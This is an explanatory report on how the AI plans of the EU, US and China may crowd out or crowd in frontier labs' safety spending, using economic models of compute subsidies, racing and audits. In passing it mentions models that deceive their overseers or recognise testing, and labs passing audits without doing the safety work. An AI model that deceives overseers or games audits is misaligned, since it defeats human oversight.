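# How National AI Plans Affect Frontier Labs' Investment in Safety

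## What national AI plans target and what counts as safety investment

A national AI plan sets out what a government wants from artificial intelligence over the next several years, including how fast the industry should grow, how many firms and offices should use the technology, and what the state will build, fund or deregulate to get there. The European Union, the United States and China all issued such plans between April 2025 and March 2026. Their goals are relevant to many companies, including frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. These labs also put some of their money, staff time and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that models run on) into safety, meaning work to make their models less likely to cause serious harm. No study has yet isolated how the government goals affect that investment,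 and there are three competing answers.

One answer is that planning targets crowd safety out. A government that wants growth and wide use rewards speed, and a lab has a limited number of good researchers and chips, so those it moves towards the target must be taken from other work, which can include safety. The opposite answer is that the targets help pay for safety. Subsidies and sales leave labs with more to spend, and a state that funds research or buys AI systems can ask for safety work in return. A third answer is that the plans matter little, because frontier labs get their money from investors and customers and would spend it in much the same way without the plans.

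### The headline targets

China's numerical targets come from two documents. The first, the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, has a table of twenty indicators, two of which bear on AI. The core industries of the digital economy are to grow from 10.5% of GDP in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030, and spending on research and development is to rise by more than 7% a year, according to the English translation by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform (*Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*). The goals for the use of AI come from the second document, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually shortened to AI+, which was issued by the State Council, China's cabinet.

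The European Union's main plan is the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), whose largest figure is €200 billion of investment under the InvestAI initiative. The EU's target for business use of AI comes from an earlier legal act, the Decision on the Digital Decade Policy Programme 2030. The American plan of July 2025 is mostly a list of actions for federal agencies. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counts 103 of them.

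| Government | Goal | Date | Where the goal stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Smart devices and AI agents: adoption above 70%, then above 90% | 2027 and 2030 | AI+ document |
| China | Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP | 2030 | Five-year plan, indicator table |
| China | Research and development spending up by more than 7% a year | 2026–2030 | Five-year plan, indicator table |
| China | 10 trillion yuan of AI-related output | – | A projection, absent from the indicator table |
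| EU | €200 billion of AI investment, €20 billion of it for up to five very large computing sites ("gigafactories") | – | AI Continent Action Plan |
| EU | Data centre capacity at least tripled | Within five to seven years | AI Continent Action Plan |
| EU | At least 75% of firms using cloud computing, big data or AI | 2030 | Digital Decade Decision |
| US | 103 recommended actions, few with quantities | – | AI Action Plan |

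Several of these figures are less firm or less precise than they appear. The 10 trillion yuan appears neither among the plan's twenty indicators nor in its part on AI and the digital economy, so it is better treated as a forecast than as a goal officials are accountable for meeting. The AI+ percentages have no stated denominator and could be shares of people, firms or devices. Since the five-year plan counts AI-enabled phones, computers and robots as "intelligent terminals", a phone maker may contribute more to reaching the 90% than a frontier lab does.

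A firm counts towards the European Union's 75% adoption target if it uses any one of cloud computing, data analytics or AI, so a company that rents cloud storage and uses no AI counts in full. CADE (2026), summarising the Commission's latest progress report, reports that 46.7% of firms use cloud computing, 39.9% use data analytics and nearly 20% use AI. The Union could in principle reach its target through cloud services alone. The €200 billion is the amount the Commission intends to "mobilise", not a budget. For the gigafactories, the Commission envisages public grants and guarantees, with private proponents financing the rest.

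China's research spending grew by 9.1% in 2025, already faster than its 7% growth target. The target covers all research in the country, from rare-earth chemistry to language models, regardless of purpose. The salary of a researcher who studies how models deceive their users counts towards it in the same way as the salary of one who makes models more powerful.

No comparable figure exists for the United States. The US plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, names slow adoption in large organisations as the bottleneck and proposes a "try-first" culture across industry, but it sets no target share of firms or target year. Its actions are steps such as "issue a request for information" or "convene stakeholders", and most have a responsible agency. As of August 27, 2026, the Wilson Center judged seven of the 103 recommended actions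 complete, 54 partly implemented and nine in progress, and could not verify any progress on the remaining 33 from public records. It found the record strongest where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by publishing a document, and weaker where something had to be built or paid for.

That pattern gives the third answer some support, but less than it might seem, because much of the American plan consists of removing rules, and removing a rule can change what a lab does without any public spending.

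The American and Chinese plans differ in form but agree on a good deal. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the Chinese plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics points out that both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want faster development and wider use. Chorzempa sees them differing over the role of the state, with Washington mainly clearing obstacles while Beijing itself organises chips, computing networks and data.

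### Binding and expected indicators

Chinese planners classify their indicators as either binding or expected (EUCLERA translates "expected" as "anticipatory" or "indicative"). The government divides the goal for a binding indicator among regions and departments. For an expected indicator, it commits to creating favourable policies and laws but leaves the result largely to companies and markets. Eight of the twenty indicators in the current plan are binding. They cover average years of schooling, carbon emissions per unit of GDP, the share of non-fossil energy, air quality, water quality, forest cover, and the capacity to produce grain and energy. The other twelve, including GDP growth, are expected.

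Both indicators that bear on AI are labeled "expected". The adoption goals in the AI+ document are outside the table and have neither label. So no Chinese lab has a legal duty to help reach any of these targets, and one could conclude that they have no practical effect. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute comes fairly close to that view in the DigiChina forum, where he describes five-year plans as high-level guidance that long ago lost its "planning aura".

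China's planning law, adopted in March 2026, does however give officials a reason to pursue expected indicators as well as binding ones. *Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026) presents the final text alongside three earlier drafts. Article 23 requires the government to break the plan's main indicators down into yearly targets. Article 27 directs central government funds first to the plan's major tasks and projects. Article 34 makes the plan's implementation an important reference for judging how well regions and departments have done their duty. None of these articles separates binding indicators from expected ones, so a provincial official has a reason to care about the digital share of GDP even without being assigned a share of that target.

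Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also in the forum, describes how local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional digitalisation targets and national performance indicators, often without considering whether the local grid could power them or whether anyone wanted the capacity. The current plan tries to curb this. Triolo, though sceptical about planning, notes that large Chinese banks began lending more to technology firms around the time the plan appeared, with some aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by about 30%. Neither observation concerns safety, but they suggest that a non-binding target affects a lab through officials or bankers, who respond to it in ways that make computing capacity or credit easier for the lab to get.

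Europe's adoption target has an even softer mechanism, which places no obligations on companies. Member states file national roadmaps, and a state that falls well behind may enter a "structured dialogue" with the Commission under the Decision.

The Chinese table has a security category, but its two indicators are grain and energy. AI risk appears in the plan's text but has no numerical indicator, so an official who wants to show results on AI can report growth and use much more easily than safety.

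### What counts as safety investment

Whether a target crowds out safety investment depends on what counts as safety investment. A narrow definition covers alignment research, which tries to get models to do what their developers intend, and research on dangerous capabilities, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A broad definition adds monitoring (watching how people use a model and stopping misuse), security (protecting the model and the systems it runs on from theft) and compliance with the law.

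A hypothetical lab has a budget of $1 billion. In the second year, a government adoption drive brings it many new customers, and its budget grows by half.

| Spending, $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and training | 600 | 900 |
| Serving customers, sales, administration | 280 | 390 |
| Alignment research | 15 | 15 |
| Dangerous-capability research | 10 | 10 |
| Monitoring | 30 | 70 |
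| Security | 45 | 80 |
| Compliance | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Safety share, narrow definition | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Safety share, broad definition | 12% | 14% |

In the first year the two definitions differ by a factor of almost five. The second year is more troubling because the narrow share falls while the broad share rises, so a critic and a defender of the adoption drive could each quote a correct figure from the same accounts. A similar split would be likely with other numbers, because more customers mean more use to monitor and usually more legal obligations. Spending on monitoring and compliance therefore tends to rise with deployment, while spending on alignment research has no comparable link to it.

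The share also depends on the denominator. The lab's narrow share in the first year is 4% instead of 2.5% when measured against research spending alone, meaning capability research plus the two narrow items. Measuring the share of staff or compute would give different figures again.

The case for the narrow definition is that it isolates the work a lab would be most tempted to skip. Customers notice an outage or a data breach, so even a lab that cares only about profit will pay for some security. They are less likely to notice that nobody studied whether the next model might deceive its overseers. One objection is that the narrow definition leaves out security and monitoring, which prevent harm today, and that a stolen model is dangerous however much alignment research went into it. The definition is also hard to apply, because methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also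 make it a better product. An accountant could book the same project as safety or as product development.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm, according to a translator's note from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents. A Chinese budget line containing the word may refer to alignment work, firewalls, or both, and the translator has to decide which is meant.

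### Crowding out, crowding in and relabelling

The terms "crowding out" and "crowding in" come from the economics of public spending, and European officials already apply them to AI. The Digital Decade Decision warns against public support "crowding out private financing", and the European Commission hopes that InvestAI will crowd in private investment. Both uses refer to private money for technology in general. For safety, the terms need a narrower meaning. A policy crowds out safety if it causes labs to invest less in safety than they would have without it, and crowds in safety if it causes them to invest more of their own resources in it. InvestAI could therefore crowd in a great deal of private money for data centres while crowding out safety, if people who might have done safety work ran the new machines instead.

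Suppose the invented lab would spend $25 million of its own money on alignment and dangerous-capability research, and a government gives it another $10 million for the same purpose. If the lab still spends $25 million of its own, the total rises to $35 million, and the grant has crowded nothing in or out. If the lab cuts its own spending to $18 million, the total still rises, to $28 million, but the grant has crowded out $7 million of private spending. If the lab instead raises its own spending to $30 million because the grant made a larger project worthwhile, the grant has crowded in $5 million.

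Relabelling, which means reporting existing work under a favoured heading, can imitate that last case. If a government rewarded safety spending, the invented lab could find $40 million of reliability testing within its $600 million of capability research and call it safety. Its narrow share would rise from 2.5% to 6.5% with no change in the work. The incentive can also run the other way. Where a government favours growth and is suspicious of safety talk, a lab may file alignment work under product quality, and an outsider would see a decline in safety spending that never happened.

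### The missing comparison group

All these definitions contain the words "than they would have without it", and that is where measurement gets stuck. Write S for a lab's safety spending. The effect of a plan is

*S* (with the plan) − *S* (without the plan),

and for any given lab and year only one of the two quantities can ever exist. Researchers usually get round this with a comparison group. If a plan reached only half of a country's labs, one could take the change in safety spending at those labs and subtract the change at the others. Say spending rose from 25 to 30 at the labs the plan reached, and from 25 to 34 at the rest. The estimate would be 5 − 9 = −4, which is crowding out, even though every lab spent more on safety than before.

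A national plan affects every lab in the country at once, which leaves no unaffected domestic labs for comparison. Comparing the same labs before and after the plan is a poor substitute, because their revenues, their models' abilities and the laws that govern them all change in the same months. Labs also influence plans. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new Chinese plan and six in the 2021 plan, and the most natural explanation is how much AI advanced in between. If safety spending fell after such a plan, the cause might be the same commercial boom that made AI more prominent in the plan.

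American labs cannot serve as a comparison for how Chinese labs would behave without a national plan, because American labs had a plan of their own within months and do not face the export controls on advanced chips that Chinese labs do. Regional differences within each country are unlikely to provide a comparison either, because a frontier lab typically trains one model for its whole market, wherever its offices are. Those differences do exist. Under Article 36 of the Chinese planning law, provinces write plans that must fit the national one while reflecting local conditions, and the American plan asks agencies to weigh a state's AI rules when they award certain funds.

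Labs differ in their exposure to national AI plans. For example, only some sell to ministries or train on subsidised compute. Researchers can compare more exposed labs with less exposed ones, but each group contains very few labs. These comparisons also have a selection problem, because labs choose whether to seek government business, and those that do may have treated safety differently from the start.

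## Models of subsidised compute and safety spending

In a formal model, an economist can cut the price of compute, hold everything else constant and work out how a lab would respond. That comparison is never possible with real national plans. But the result depends on a few numbers, such as how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it grows more capable, and nobody has yet estimated them from labs' own data.

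### The safety tax and the price of compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study labs that compete to develop a powerful and possibly dangerous technology. Each lab buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. Two formulas turn the compute into results:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

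A and B measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how well the work scales, so with an exponent of 0.5 a lab needs four times the compute to get twice the result. The last exponent, θ, is the safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. When θ is large, every gain in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe. θ could be close to zero or negative if only safe systems sell, and Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a possible example.

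The labs then race for a prize. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so a lab with three times its only rival's performance wins 75% of the time. The winner gets a payoff of 1 and the others get nothing.

"Safety" in the second formula means the odds against a disaster. A value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the lab doesn't cause one. In the basic version of the model, any lab can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, so if two labs each have a safety of 4, the chance of no disaster is 64%. A disaster destroys the prize, and every lab loses a further amount, *d*. A lab that reduces its safety therefore endangers its own prize, but it ignores the losses it may impose on its rivals.

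Each lab picks the two amounts of compute that give it the best expected payoff after compute costs. In equilibrium, no lab can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Jensen and colleagues found no general formula for the equilibrium, so they searched for it numerically, starting from a guess and updating each lab's choice in response to its rival's last choice until the choices stopped changing.

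Their first claim concerns identical labs that all pay the same price. Dearer compute makes a safe outcome more likely if, and only if, θ is greater than α/β. (The paper's introduction words this condition the other way round, but the formal claim agrees with the algebra.) Putting the first formula into the second shows why:

safety = (A ÷ B^θ) × (compute for safety)^α × (compute for performance)^(−θβ)

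Compute spent on safety raises the odds of a safe outcome at a rate set by α, and compute spent on performance lowers them at a rate set by θβ. A lab that doubles both multiplies its odds by 2^(α − θβ), so the odds improve only if θ is less than α/β.

Suppose α = β = 0.5, so that the dividing line is θ = 1, and a lab starts with odds of safety of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. If θ is 0.5, doubling both inputs raises the odds to about 4.8 to 1 and the chance of safety to about 83%. If θ is 1.5, the same doubling lowers the odds to about 3.4 to 1 and the chance to about 77%, even though the lab is using twice as much safety compute.

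This arithmetic holds the split between safety and performance fixed, and a lab facing cheaper compute would probably change the split too. The equilibrium still moves in the same direction. Jensen and colleagues do not report this particular case, but one can solve their equations for two identical labs that lose only the prize in a disaster (*d* = 0). Halving the price of compute then has these effects on each lab:

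| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lab causes no disaster | 80% → 82% | 80% → 79% |
| Amount of compute for safety | up 89% | up 105% |
| Money spent on safety | down 5% | up 3% |
| Safety's share of the lab's compute | 33% → 31% | 50% → 54% |

In the first column, systems become safer, so further safety work achieves less and labs devote a smaller share of their spending to it. In the second, systems become more dangerous and the safety share rises, but not enough to offset the added danger. Judging the subsidy by the labs' safety share would therefore get its effect on risk backwards. In the first column, cheaper compute even reduces the amount of money labs spend on safety, while making disaster less likely.

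In the model, the effect of subsidies therefore depends on θ, and there is little evidence on its value. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment at Anthropic in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as the models grew. This is some reason to think the safety tax was modest for such chatbots, but it is weak evidence about systems that can act for days without supervision or recognise when someone is testing them.

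The model also leaves out staff. Jensen and colleagues justify this partly by arguing that labs can respond to a price change more easily by buying chips than by hiring researchers. But if safety work depends more on scarce researchers than capability research does, then α is low relative to β, the dividing line falls, and a compute subsidy is more likely to do harm. The three researchers tested each claim at many combinations of values and accepted it if it held at all of them, but they did not prove the claims mathematically.

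### One champion or many vouchers

A government seldom lowers the price of compute equally for all labs, and may instead back one national champion. In the model, as one lab's price of compute approaches zero while its rival's stays the same, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%, provided that the labs would lose more than the prize in a disaster. The rival can no longer compete, so the favoured lab can put its cheap compute into safety instead of performance.

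Unless the safety tax is low, small cuts in the price the champion pays for compute make a disaster more likely, and only much larger cuts reverse this. A government with a limited budget could easily stop at a subsidy that raises the risk.

The result also depends on the prize having a fixed size. Jensen and colleagues note that it no longer strictly holds if performance is valuable for its own sake, because a lab without serious rivals might then keep pushing for more. A real champion is in a similar position, since its government wants more capable AI for growth and strategic advantage. Its strongest rivals may also be abroad, where the sponsoring government can't reach them but their own government can fund them. If two governments each back a champion, compute becomes cheaper for both labs, and the outcome again depends on θ.

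Jensen and colleagues modelled moderate subsidies by having the favoured lab pay half its competitor's price for compute. When one lab is twice as productive as the other at turning compute into performance, the best policy depends on the safety tax. If the tax is moderately high, subsidising the stronger lab beats the alternatives, because a longer lead eases some of the competitive pressure on it. If the tax is very high, it is best to subsidise neither lab. If the tax is low, subsidising the stronger lab can be the wrong choice, because a widening gap pushes the weaker lab to cut corners on safety, and in the basic model the weaker lab can also cause a disaster.

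The model supports funding the most cautious lab only in special circumstances. If "cautious" means believing that safety is hard to achieve, the cautious lab is the better recipient when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the two labs' beliefs are closer, the same subsidy may do more good at the less cautious lab. When any lab can cause a disaster, even a wide gap in beliefs does not determine which lab is the better recipient.

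Caution can also mean expecting a disaster to do more damage. Under this definition, subsidising the *less* cautious lab is safer for many of the values tested, because a less cautious lab that falls behind cuts more of its safety work to catch up than a cautious one would. These comparisons cover which of two labs should get a given subsidy, but not whether the government should provide one.

Compute vouchers, which let many firms pay part of their computing bill with public money, come closer to the model's equal price cut. They may also bring new competitors into the race, which Jensen and colleagues leave out by keeping the number of labs fixed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) varies the number of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. In its model, splitting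 a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves effort from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. In an account published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Vouchers for new frontier labs would tend to increase the number of competitors instead.

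Most firms that receive vouchers will never train a frontier model, though. A hospital supplier that uses its voucher to adapt an existing model is a frontier lab's customer rather than its competitor. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models subsidies for the compute used in such adaptation, known as fine-tuning. In its model, these subsidies always raise the profits of the company that provides the underlying model, while the firms building on it can lose if compute is expensive enough. This supports one premise of the crowding-in argument, that public money leaves labs with more to spend, but it doesn't show whether they spend any of it on safety.

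### Taking compute from customers or from research

New customers also need compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one lab that initially allocates 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The lab is in an 18-month "takeoff period" in which its AI progresses from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. A regulator wants more compute for safety research, and it has to come from either capability research or customers.

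If a lab takes compute for safety research from its customers' share, customers get less service now, but better models still arrive on schedule. If the lab takes it from capability research instead, customers keep their present share but wait longer for better models, and for the lab to finish its capability research and give them that compute too. The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but it also prolongs the risk from existing models.

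Gan compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research, measuring both by the customer service lost. Which option reduces risk with less lost service depends on the share of compute that customers can use once the capability research is finished. With Gan's baseline numbers, it is better to take compute from customers when that share is above 63.5%, and from research when it is below. If customers could use everything research frees up, their share would rise to 95%, so the compute should come from customers. If they could use no more than their original 45%, compute should come from research as well.

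The regulator also caps how much service customers may lose. Gan assumes that the value of service grows with the square root of compute, so cutting the customers' share from *i*₀ to *i* leaves them with √(*i*/*i*₀) of the original value. A cap of *b* therefore allows cuts until

√(*i*/*i*₀) = 1 − *b*.

With a cap of 11.5%, the share of compute used to serve customers can fall from 45% to 35.2%, which raises the share for safety research from 5% to 14.8%. In Gan's main scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%, or to 51% if the lab does most of the extra safety work early.

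Gan does not model deployment targets, but their effect can be inferred from the framework. Suppose a target in effect guarantees customers their 45% share. The lab must then take any extra safety compute from capability research, even where taking it from customers would have reduced risk by the same amount with less loss of service. On Gan's figures for that case, a unit taken from research reduces service to customers by about 1.7 times as much as a unit taken from them directly, and removes 25% more risk. The same reduction in risk therefore means losing about a third more service. A lab that refused to slow its research would not make the reduction at all, so safety would be worse than without the target, even though no one had cut an existing safety budget. Where taking compute from research already meant less loss of service, the guarantee would add little or no loss.

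It is unclear which of these cases applies to real labs, because modest changes in the assumptions move the threshold a long way. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute at the start, instead of 50%, it is the better source of compute for safety however much customers could use. In one lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that figure includes free users. How the value of serving customers grows with compute matters even more. If it grows with the fourth root of compute, safety compute should always come from research, but if it grows with the three-quarters power, safety compute should come from customers even when they have no use for the compute that research will free. Gan calls the exponent a choice about how to value services and does not estimate it.

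The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests a policy that resembles a deployment target. Government could require labs to spend a minimum share of compute on outside customers and another on safety research, which together would limit the compute left for capability research. The headline targets in the European and Chinese plans include no minimum for safety, so a lab short of chips could serve its new customers by taking compute from safety research. However, those targets count adopters instead of compute, and a European firm can count towards the EU's 75% without using AI, so much of the growth in adoption may place no extra demand on a frontier lab's chips.

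A plan that subsidises data centres would increase the total stock of compute. Gan takes that stock as given, but the effect of increasing it can be inferred from the equations. In the baseline, capability research speeds up with the amount of compute it gets, whereas the rate of safety learning depends only on the share of compute given to safety research. A subsidy that expanded all three uses of compute in proportion would therefore bring dangerous capabilities sooner without speeding up safety learning. With Gan's baseline values, this raises the total risk. The subsidy would instead lower the risk if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, because the lab would then learn little from extra time, which would mostly prolong its exposure to danger.

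Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumed the starting shares of compute. Lowering the probability to 25% does not change the threshold, so the comparison between customers and research holds without assuming a very high risk. The comparison does assume that the lab obeys the regulator and has no aims of its own. The model represents competition only as a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. A real lab in a race might give up customers, safety work or profit before it accepted a delay that long.

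### Buyers who pay for safer models

Customers compete with safety research for chips, but they may also be willing to pay for the results of that research. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer travellers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency faces the complaints or the fine, so it is willing to pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes, or to train the model further on its own data.

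The provider first chooses its safety investment, then bargains with each firm over the fee for access. The firms then decide how much safety training to add and how much to sell. In the main version, the provider has no legal liability and no reputation to lose, so it invests in safety only because a safer model earns it a higher fee.

The fee a provider negotiates with each client captures only part of the benefit of safety training. Suppose further training would cost the provider $12 million and save each of five client firms $4 million in accidents. The clients would save $20 million in total, but if bargaining gives the provider half of those savings, it collects only $10 million and doesn't do the training. The clients would be better off paying for the training together, but each negotiates alone. With seven clients, the provider would collect $14 million and go ahead.

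A deployment target that increased the number of client firms could lead the provider to invest more in safety, although Tsoy does not discuss such targets. The provider could spread the cost of a safer model over more buyers, and in Tsoy's equations its safety investment never falls as the number of clients grows. The effect on the clients' own safety spending is less predictable. Competition encourages each client to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because having fewer accidents helps it take business from the others. But more competition also lowers each client's profit, which reduces how much it has reason to spend on preventing accidents.

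Tsoy compares several policies:

- **Audits** that set a minimum level of safety never reduce total safety investment in the model. Clients may do less once the provider does more, but the total does not fall. If the minimum is too strict, the provider may leave the market or firms may decide not to use AI, which would work against a deployment target.
- **Fines** for accidents make safety more valuable to clients and so raise investment. They also lower profits and may slow adoption.
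- **Subsidies** for safety work can raise both investment and profits, at public expense, but they have to reach the right party. While clients are still adding safety training of their own, a subsidy to the provider merely replaces some of it and leaves the total unchanged. It raises the total only once the clients have stopped.

The result that a light audit does no harm depends on the model's assumptions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) also models a general-purpose developer that invests first and a specialist firm that builds on its work, with the two sharing the revenue. In that model, a weak minimum standard can lower safety investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to the paper's simpler assumption about the cost of safety and to the absence of bargaining and of competition among client firms. Nobody has tested either model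 against the behaviour of actual providers, so the result is still a conjecture. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, and a lab that could pass an audit without doing the work would have less reason to invest.

The larger limitation is that Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies frequent, smaller failures, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, that become rarer with more training data. A travel agency will pay to avoid those failures, but it has much less reason to pay for safety research in the narrow sense, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

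Tsoy also assumes that safety training does not make the model less useful, which removes most of the safety tax central to Jensen and colleagues' model. A subsidy for safety work looks better than one for compute partly because of this assumption and partly because a lab can use subsidised compute for anything. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying a compromise in which a lab gets discounted compute only if it commits to a certain level of safety. The government would then need a way to check that the lab had kept its commitment.

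## Models and an experiment on racing and safety

The models of subsidised compute change what a lab pays for chips but keep the reward for winning fixed. A national plan could also raise that reward. The White House titled its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race*, and a government that sees AI as a race may favour the leading lab with contracts or political protection. Labs that expect a larger reward for coming first have a stronger reason to hurry, and hurrying leaves less time for safety work.

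*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of how racing can reduce safety. In the model, competing teams choose only once how careful to be, and they can become less careful when they place a higher value on finishing first. Later models add numbers and let firms react to each other.

### A shared danger and a private prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs in the same takeoff period as Gan's work on dividing compute. The labs hurry for two reasons. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three, but each lab counts only its own third of that loss. The labs also compete for commercial leadership, a prize that accounts for half of what they stand to gain. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all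 three are level.

Delay gives safety research time to catch up, so each extra month removes some danger. Gan calculates how much danger a month of delay must remove for a lab to accept it. Gan measures this danger as cumulative hazard, where a cut of 1% raises the chance of getting through safely by about 1%.

A month's delay lowers a lab's expected profit by 0.25% because profits arrive later, and by another 2.5% because the lab is less likely to win the prize. The lab counts only a third of the danger removed, so waiting is worthwhile only if the month removes three times the total loss, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, all three wait together. Their odds of winning don't change and they count all the danger removed, so a month's wait is worthwhile if it removes just 0.25%.

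| | Danger a month must remove | Compute for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both forces | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Prize, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Shared danger, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule, with neither force | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under the common rule. That rule nearly halts capability research, which gets only 0.06% of compute. If the rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most a year, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

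All of these numbers are hypothetical. The 18 months and the 75% again come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put the assumed half of their compute into capability research. The model therefore can't show that real labs race, only how strong the incentive to win would have to be if they do.

The share of the gap between racing and the common rule that is attributed to the prize depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it adds, the probability drops to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Ignoring two thirds of the danger triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the prize,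 so removing either force also weakens the other. A government could therefore achieve most of the same improvement either by shrinking the prize or by making labs answer for all the danger they create.

The contest explains 65% of the gap, averaged over both orders. Its average share falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If that probability is below about 12%, the prize explains none of the gap, because impatience and the shared danger already make labs race at the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%. Those estimates aren't specific to a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous, but they are low enough to put the prize's role in doubt.

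In the main scenario, the prize is worth three times as much as the ordinary business that each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins. Changing that ratio has a large effect. If the prize is worth the same as the business, labs devote 8% of compute to capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 49%. If it is worth nine times as much, they devote 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability is 81%.

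Gan's model comes closest to calculating what a race-minded plan might do, but it does not calculate the crowding out of safety research. It holds that research at 5% of compute throughout, so a lab that races harder takes the extra compute from its customers. Safety suffers because the research lasts 18 months instead of 69, an effect that the safety share alone would not reveal.

Gan also models requiring every lab to spend a larger share of its compute on safety. At 25%, the probability of catastrophe under racing falls from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety share. Part of the difference arises because greater safety lets labs race faster. They raise capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, leaving none for customers. Making safety research more productive also speeds up the race, which cancels 26% to 34% of the gain in Gan's calculations.

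Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Its audits could lower risk by getting labs to do more safety work, but the 25% case suggests that the reduction would be limited if labs' speed stayed unrestricted. Gan does not model how well the audits work.

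### When firms slow down unaided

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and each can see the other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. To "pace" is to advance no faster than safety knowledge does.

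Whether profit-seeking firms pace depends on the danger and on three other numbers. The speed of safety progress, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, is *g*. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. In the simplest case, in which the danger is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, there are two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), permanent joint pacing is not an equilibrium, and racing is.
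- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the growth in profits that the two firms give up by pacing together. If the danger is smaller than this, they would rather race even if they could trust each other. The upper cutoff is what a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. It is higher because the rival's progress hurts the firm whether or not the firm paces. Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace together, but each will race if it expects the other to.

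With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so racing and pacing are both equilibria at a danger of 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh do not model government plans, but their cutoffs imply how different plans would affect the outcome. A plan that made capability more profitable, raising *α* to 3, would move the cutoffs to 1 and 1.5, and pacing would no longer be an equilibrium at that danger. A plan that made a rival's progress hurt a firm more, raising *β* to 1.5, would lower only the first cutoff, to 0.25. Pacing would then be possible over a wider range of dangers, because firms would gain less from racing together. Public money that sped up safety research, raising *g* to 0.75, would lower the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a danger of 0.9.

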